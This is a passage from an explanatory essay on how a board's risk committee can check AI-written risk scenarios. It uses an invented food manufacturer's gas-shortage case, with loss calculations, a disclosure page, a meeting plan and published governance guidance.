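Directors and managers know the company's operations. The stock-ordering experiment is the best evidence that such knowledge improves on an AI's answer, because participants won by noticing things about their own deliveries. But hands-on experience doesn't always make people better forecasters. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites work by Peterson and Wu, who found that entrepreneurs with experience carrying out projects were worse at predicting when a product would reach the market. The invented manufacturer's plant manager may be the best person to ask how the ovens restart, but the committee should check the five days against the maintenance log.

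Only the board can decide how much loss the company should be willing to bear, because this is a choice rather than a prediction. An AI can still make that choice for the board by accident. Baek and colleagues found that language models working alone adapted poorly to differences in the cost of ordering too much or too little. Similarly, calling a £16.5m loss "manageable" implies an attitude to risk that nobody at the invented manufacturer specified. Directors can correct this without technical training by saying how much headroom they want above the covenant.

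Directors may also know what other parties would do. A director who has negotiated with the bank might know whether it would waive a small breach, and one who has worked for a supermarket might know how soon it would change supplier. This argument is strong, but there is little evidence for it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* says its test left out competitors' reactions and a company's own execution, among other things, so the test doesn't show whether people or models would predict them better. Heise's *AI as boss* gives some reason to think people have an advantage when conditions change suddenly. In a University of Cambridge business simulation, ChatGPT-4o, which is now several generations old, beat human players on many measures but coped badly with unexpected events, which are what a risk scenario describes.

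There is much clearer evidence that executives are poor at judging how uncertain they should be. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which American finance chiefs gave ranges that should have contained the stock market's return 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 36% of the time. GPT-4o's ranges, which were for individual shares, contained the return 69% of the time. If the finance chiefs' ranges were centred correctly and their errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%.

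The same correction would greatly widen an estimate of lost days. A manager who is 80% sure of 20 to 50 days has allowed 15 days either side of 35. Multiplying that margin by 2.7 raises the upper end to about 76 days, far above the 51.25 that would break the invented manufacturer's covenant. Oven repairs are surely easier to predict than the stock market, so the full correction is too large, but directors who widen their ranges will be adjusting them in the right direction.

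Both people and models predict rare events poorly, as the finance chiefs and the models imitating them did with the pandemic in *CFOs Meet LLMs*. To estimate the probability of a shortage, the committee should use records of past shortages rather than the directors' guesses or the AI's.

These findings favour splitting the work between the AI and the directors over having directors approve a finished answer. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that other features of those experiments could explain the result. For the gas paper, the AI could propose causes of a shortage, past records could set the range of lost days, and directors could judge the supermarkets, the bank and the company's tolerance for loss. Someone else would still need to catch technical mistakes.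 *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) found financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information in four AI tools' share recommendations. The tools did better when people guided and supervised them, but a director can correct only the financial misconceptions they recognise.

### Scoring the review of an event that may never happen

A risk scenario is harder to check than a forecast of Nvidia's share price, which can be compared with the actual price after a month. The scenario estimates that the company would lose £16.5m if a certain shortage occurred, and in most winters it doesn't occur. If the chance is 5% each winter, the invented manufacturer would have to wait 45 years for a 90% chance of seeing at least one shortage (1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90). A real shortage would also differ from the scenario in length and price, so it would test only parts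 of the paper. Nor does a mild winter prove that the committee wasted money on a fuel tank, because the tank is insurance against a shortage.

The committee's work can still leave a record worth scoring.

**Planted errors.** *The Forecast Critic* (2025) describes a test in which researchers deliberately distorted sales forecasts and asked reviewers to find the bad ones. The measure was the F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms:

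F1 = 2 × errors found ÷ (2 × errors found + false alarms + errors missed).

A human expert scored 0.97 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, scored 0.88. The distortions were fairly obvious and the expert knew the field, so a committee of non-specialists shouldn't expect to do as well as the expert.

Suppose the invented manufacturer's company secretary puts ten errors into a set of practice papers and gives the papers to the committee and to an AI reviewer.

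| Reviewer | Errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| AI alone | 8 | 8 | 0.62 |
| Committee after reading the AI's list | 10 | 4 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the directors improved on the AI's result by finding the two errors it missed and dismissing four of its eight false alarms. If they had caught only errors the AI had already found and had dismissed some of its correct objections, the company would have done better to use the AI alone. Ten errors are too few for a firm conclusion, so the secretary would need to repeat the exercise over several meetings.

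The minutes can show which assumptions were missing from the AI's paper until a director raised them. It makes more sense to record how much each addition changed the estimated loss than to count the additions, because a count would reward long lists, which the startup experiment gives little reason to value. In the gas scenario, including lost supermarket customers adds £4m to the loss, but nobody can calculate the effect of a remark about "wider geopolitical uncertainty".

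To test whether the committee improves decisions, the company can record the AI's recommendation before the committee meets, then run both the recommendation and the committee's decision through the same range of possible shortages. In the earlier calculation, the company broke the covenant in 39% of combinations if it did nothing and in 19% if it bought ten days of back-up fuel. If the AI recommended doing nothing and the committee bought the fuel, the review removed about half of the modelled failures, at a cost the finance team can state. The comparison is only as good as the ranges, which managers chose, but the company can make it without waiting for a shortage.

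The company can also compare people with the AI on smaller questions whose answers it will later learn. Before each planned shutdown, the plant manager and the AI could both estimate how many days it will last, and every quarter the treasurer and the AI could both forecast the price of gas. After twenty or thirty such forecasts, the hypothetical committee might find that the plant manager is more accurate than the AI on shutdowns but the treasurer is less accurate on gas prices. It would then have some basis for deciding whose figure to use when they disagree.

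## A committee meeting worked through

The risk committee of the invented manufacturer has 90 minutes to decide what to do about a gas shortage. This illustrative procedure borrows from all four views of the director's job. Researchers have tested some of its parts, but nobody has tested the whole procedure on a real committee.

### Before the meeting

Two weeks before the meeting, the company secretary sends the five directors a short description of the shortage, without figures. A pipeline fails in a cold January and the government rations gas to industry. Each director replies privately with an estimate of the production days lost, the main reason for that estimate, and the smallest headroom above the loan covenant they would accept. The last answer defines "manageable" in pounds before anyone has seen the projected loss.

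*AI use by directors and boards*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, recommends a similar order for meetings where a board uses AI live. Members should contribute before anyone prompts the AI, so that they don't anchor on its answer. Suppose the invented company's directors write down 14, 20, 25, 40 and 60 lost days, and minimum headrooms between £3m and £8m.

An engineer from another site, a sales manager and an outside accountant review the scenario. The secretary then sends it out with a one-page disclosure.

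| Item | Entry on the disclosure page |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide this winter's gas hedging and whether to talk to the bank. Not a forecast, and not for setting insurance |
| Prompt | A risk analyst wrote it on 12 October and discarded three drafts, two of them as too mild |
| Severity | Nobody set a figure. The analyst asked for a "severe" shortage, and the model returned 30 lost days and a 60% price rise |
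| Model | Rented language model, version 4.2. The company secretary holds the prompt, attachments and drafts |
| Lost production days | 38 (range 15 to 60): 25 of rationing (language model, no source), 5 to restart (maintenance log), 8 to repair ovens (engineer) |
| Rise in energy price | 60% (range 30% to 150%). Language model, no source |
| Unhedged share of energy | 50% (range 30% to 90%). Gas contracts |
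| Lost customers | £4m (range £2m to £6m). Sales manager, from two supermarket contracts |
| Figures from the accounts | £0.4m profit per lost day, £15m annual energy bill |
| Reruns | Ten repeats gave 22 to 46 lost days before oven repairs, averaging 32. Without the word "severe", the average was 19 |
| Objections accepted | Engineer: eight days for cracked ovens. Sales manager: lost customers |
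| Objections rejected | Engineer: 45 lost days in total. Accountant: an idle plant burns less gas, so the energy cost is too high |
| Result | Loss of £23.7m, headroom of £1.3m. Before the review, £16.5m and £8.5m |
| Who answers for it | Head of risk |

The severity entry is included because the prompt largely determined the severity in Soleimani's experiment. The entry about drafts also helps, because an analyst who discards mild drafts influences the severity without writing down a number. The secretary needs to keep the attachments themselves, since a list of search terms would not be enough to repeat the exercise. Soleimani found that repeating a news search for the same dates returned different headlines.

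*Quality Questions*, Best Practice and Impact's draft guidance for British government analysts, recommends naming a commissioner, an approver and an assurer before the analysis begins. The page could list the committee's chair as commissioner, the head of risk as approver and the engineer as assurer.

The disclosure is kept to one page because directors already have too much to read. AICD quotes the chair of Australia's company regulator on board packs of 200 to 900 pages. In March 2026 an Australian court ruled in a case against the former directors of Star Entertainment, a casino company. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, the non-executive directors won because they were entitled to rely on senior executives to raise serious risks, which the executives had not done. Some of the relevant information was in appendices to the board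 packs. The Governance Institute of Australia reports that the court called condensing and prioritising such material a governance obligation. Putting the rejected objections on the page makes them less likely to get lost in an appendix.

Directors should still read the scenario, which is only two pages long. They should also keep both documents out of public chatbots. *Using AI on board papers* (Bolton, 2026) reports a technology lawyer's warning that pasting in board papers can expose confidential information and waive legal privilege.

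### The ninety minutes

| Minutes | Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Why did you write 60 days, and why did you write 14? | "It was just a feeling" | "My last factory waited five weeks for one part" |
| 10–25 | What does "manageable" mean in pounds? | "We've coped with worse" | "£1.3m of headroom, which is less than any of us would accept" |
| 25–40 | What would break the covenant? | "Only something extreme" | "A price rise of 78%, with everything else as it is on the page" |
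| 40–50 | It is March and the bank has called in our loan. What happened? | "The shortage was worse than expected" | "We had gas again but nothing to pack the food in" |
| 50–65 | Where do you still disagree with the paper? | "I'm broadly comfortable" | "Oven repairs will take 15 days, and I can show you why" |
| 65–85 | What will we do, and who will do it? | "Management will keep it under review" | "The treasurer will buy the gas by 30 November" |
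| 85–90 | What have we decided? | "We noted the paper" | The secretary reads the decision aloud |

**Private estimates.** The chair starts with the directors who gave the highest and lowest estimates. The director who wrote 14 days had assumed that the government would exempt food producers from rationing. Nobody knows whether it would, so the energy manager agrees to find out. Three of the five estimates were 25 days or fewer, well below the 38 on the page, because those directors had considered the loss of gas but not what would happen to the ovens afterwards.

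The scenario still includes the phrase "severe but manageable". The remaining headroom of £1.3m would cover about three more lost days, and even the least cautious director wanted £3m. The committee therefore rejects the word "manageable", and needs no technical knowledge to do so.

**The covenant.** In the original paper, lost days had to pass 51.25 to break the covenant, and no price rise within the agreed range could break it alone. The review changed both results. The limit is now 41.25 days, and the price rise that breaks the covenant with 38 lost days is

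(£25m − £15.2m − £4m) ÷ (£15m × 50%) = 77%.

Anything above that is a breach, and the range goes up to 150%. A committee that had seen only the original paper could reasonably have decided that hedging didn't matter much.

**The premortem.** When the directors read out their causes, one of them has written "cartons". Half of the invented manufacturer's profit comes from frozen pies, and the mill that makes the cartons dries its board with gas. The same shortage would stop the mill, and the operations director thinks it would need eight days longer than the plant to resume deliveries. That adds

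8 × £0.2m = £1.6m,

which takes the loss to £25.3m and breaks the covenant. Neither the language model nor the reviewers had mentioned packaging.

The cartons also affect a proposal management had been preparing. According to the loss model, a tank holding ten days of back-up fuel would save £4m. But if the pies have no cartons, the fuel would keep only half the business going and save about £2m.

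The committee could also ask an AI system for causes, preferably after the directors have read out their own. AICD describes a 2025 strategy day at which Women for Election, an Australian non-profit organisation, used an AI model to challenge the board's positions. The model found patterns that people had overlooked, but its replies disrupted the conversation unless the facilitator planned pauses for them. For a ten-minute exercise, it would be easier for the analyst to prompt the model afterwards and circulate any new causes.

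The chair has invited the engineer because she is the specialist who disagrees most with management, which rejected her estimate of 45 lost days. Management took its estimate of eight days for repairs from her own records of ordinary breakdowns, when no other company needed the repair crews. After a national shortage, every bakery with cracked ovens would call the same few firms, so she expects repairs to take 15 days. The head of risk replies that the company could pay a repair firm for priority. The directors can follow this argument without knowing anything about ovens, and most find her reasoning better than management's.

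Her extra seven days mostly overlap with the wait for cartons, when the company couldn't have sold the pies anyway. With 45 lost days, the cartons add only one further day for half the business, so the loss is

(45 × £0.4m) + (1 × £0.2m) + £4.5m + £4m = £26.7m.

Adding the effects of her objection and the cartons separately would have given £28.1m. The committee can test its decision with both figures, so it doesn't have to decide who is right about the ovens.

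### The decision and its record

The treasurer proposes to raise the hedged share of energy from 50% to 80%. If prices then rise by 150%, the extra energy cost is

£15m × 150% × 20% = £4.5m,

the same as the original paper gave for a 60% rise with half the energy hedged. The table shows the total loss, including the lost customers and the cartons.

| Lost days and price rise | 50% hedged | 80% hedged |
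|---|---|---|
| 38 days, prices up 60% | £25.3m | £22.6m |
| 45 days, prices up 60% | £26.7m | £24.0m |
| 38 days, prices up 150% | £32.05m | £25.3m |
| 45 days, prices up 150% | £33.45m | £26.7m |

With half its energy hedged, the company breaches the covenant in all four cases. With 80% hedged, it breaches the covenant in only two, and by much less. But if energy became 20% cheaper, the company would pay £15m × 30% × 20% = £0.9m more than if it had waited to buy the extra 30%. A supplier could also default, so the treasurer will spread the purchases across several suppliers.

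Lost production days remain the main danger, because a hedge fixes the price of gas but doesn't supply it to a factory the government has cut off. Even with 80% of its gas hedged, the company would breach the covenant after about 24 days of rationing if prices rose by 150%. The committee sets its warning level at the tenth day, which leaves about two weeks to negotiate with the bank.

Agreeing on a named owner and a definite trigger is worth the few minutes it takes. In the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, Walker and Fallon Smith argue that "continuous monitoring" isn't real oversight unless it includes specific points for someone to step in, and that when several people share accountability, nobody is accountable. They were writing about AI systems, but both points also apply to a gas shortage.

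The company secretary writes the record:

- **Decision, 10 November.** Raise the hedged share of energy from 50% to 80%, using at least three suppliers. The treasurer will do this by 30 November.
- **Reasons.** The committee did not accept that the loss was "manageable". It tested 38 and 45 lost days and price rises of 60% and 150%. The change reduced the loss in every case.
- **Remaining danger.** The operations director owns the risk of lost production days. On the tenth day of rationing she will call the chair, and the finance director will call the bank.
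- **Unsettled.** The engineer expects 45 lost days and management expects 38. The energy manager will find out whether food producers would be exempt from rationing.
- **Review, 12 January.** The operations director will bring prices for back-up fuel, a stock of cartons and a priority repair contract.

The reasons in the invented committee's record are evidence that its members asked difficult questions. A record that said only "The committee noted the scenario" would be much weaker. In *AI governance*, Lumsden (2026) reports a recent remark by the Chief Justice of New South Wales that a director who simply adopts an AI recommendation hasn't made a "conscious decision". Such a director may lose the protection that Australian law gives to informed business judgements. In the Star case, the judge cleared the non-executive directors but did not see a board "actively pressing management with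 difficult questions" (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2026).

A fuller record also gives opponents more to quote. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance warns that regulators, activists or plaintiffs' lawyers could quote a board's AI prompts selectively and use hindsight to tell a false story. AICD adds that a company may have to hand over AI transcripts of a meeting in a lawsuit, and that the transcripts may raise doubts about whether the minutes are the only authoritative account. It therefore makes sense for the secretary to write the minutes without an AI transcript. The company should also decide before the meeting how long to keep the private estimates and the prompt log, since these records may help the director who wrote 60 days if a shortage does break the covenant.

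### Low-stakes scenarios

Most scenarios don't need 90 minutes. Suppose the manufacturer's analyst uses AI to describe a strike at one depot, and even the largest loss in the agreed range is only £1m. The committee can skip the private estimates, reruns, premortem and outside specialist, and spend ten minutes on the scenario's purpose, where its severity came from, and how that largest loss compares with the headroom. It should judge the stakes by the largest loss rather than the headline figure, which made the gas scenario look fairly harmless at £16.5m.

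British government analysts have official guidance on this kind of judgement in the UK Government's *The AQuA Book*. The latest edition has a chapter on proportionality, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA book* (2025). *The AQuA Book* uses "shall" for what analysts must do in every case and "should" for what they must do unless they can explain why not. A risk committee could use "shall" for the three checks that remain and "should" for the rest.

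The purpose entry also guards against people giving a scenario more importance later. If somebody reuses the depot strike scenario to argue for a smaller credit line, its purpose has changed, and the committee should go through the steps it skipped the first time.

### Grounds for refusing to rely on a scenario

Some faults are serious enough that the committee should send the scenario back, however well it reads:

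- Nobody can produce the prompt or explain where the severity came from.
- The total doesn't follow from the figures, or a cited source doesn't exist.
- A figure that decides the outcome comes only from the model, and nobody has tested a range for it.
- Repeating the same prompt would lead to a different decision.
- Nobody outside the team that produced the scenario has examined it.

The original gas paper fails on at least two of these grounds, since it gave no source or range for the 30 lost days and no outsider had looked at them. The revised version still has a problem, because its ten reruns, with eight days added for oven repairs, range from 30 to 54 lost days and so fall on both sides of the 41.25-day limit. An analyst who happened to get a result on the other side of the limit could have brought the committee the opposite conclusion. Soleimani warns that a process built around a single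 named scenario "would not survive re-execution", whereas one built around a set of scenarios would.

The invented committee can still act because its decision doesn't depend on the AI's 30-day figure. More hedging reduces the loss whenever prices rise, and the warning level comes from the covenant. If the bank had asked how much extra credit the company needed, the answer would have depended on that one figure, and the committee should have refused to give an answer based on it.

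The committee can still act on the shortage without relying on the scenario. The chair can return the paper and name someone to revise it by a set date. Meanwhile, the company can take steps that it could reverse at little cost, such as reserving a hired boiler. For the next attempt, the committee could choose the severity itself. Soleimani recommends that a regulator or risk committee set how bad the shock is and that a language model describe how it would spread.

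### Published guidance for directors

The closest British equivalent is the Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025), a set of checklists for boards. Several of its questions apply to the gas paper. It suggests asking "Where does this information come from?" and whether reports contain AI output without clear attribution or review. Its warning signs include confident language with no source, sudden changes in tone or claims, and recommendations that nobody can trace to verifiable data. In the gas paper, "severe but manageable" had no clear source.

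The institute's short entry on AI in scenario stress testing warns that poorly understood models may create false confidence, and proposes bringing AI-assisted scenarios into risk committee discussions with an emphasis on "explainability and human challenge". The advice is sound, but the committee still has to work out what that challenge should involve. The checklists cover a company's whole use of AI, including privacy, security and staff training, so they don't go into reruns or loan covenants. AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) is similarly broad, covering strategy, structure, practices and supporting resources, so a company could carefully follow either the checklists or the guide and still receive the original gas paper.

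Lumsden's list is closer to the disclosure page. He wants boards to see why management used AI, what testing it did, where people overrode the system, and who is responsible. The fictional company's page covers all of these, if the discarded drafts count as overrides. It also gives the ranges, the reruns and the distance to the covenant, which directors need to use the answers.

The page should have included the Institute of Directors' question about whether the employees who write prompts know the subject well enough to challenge the AI's output. The analyst at the invented manufacturer has never worked in a factory, which may be why 30 days looked reasonable.
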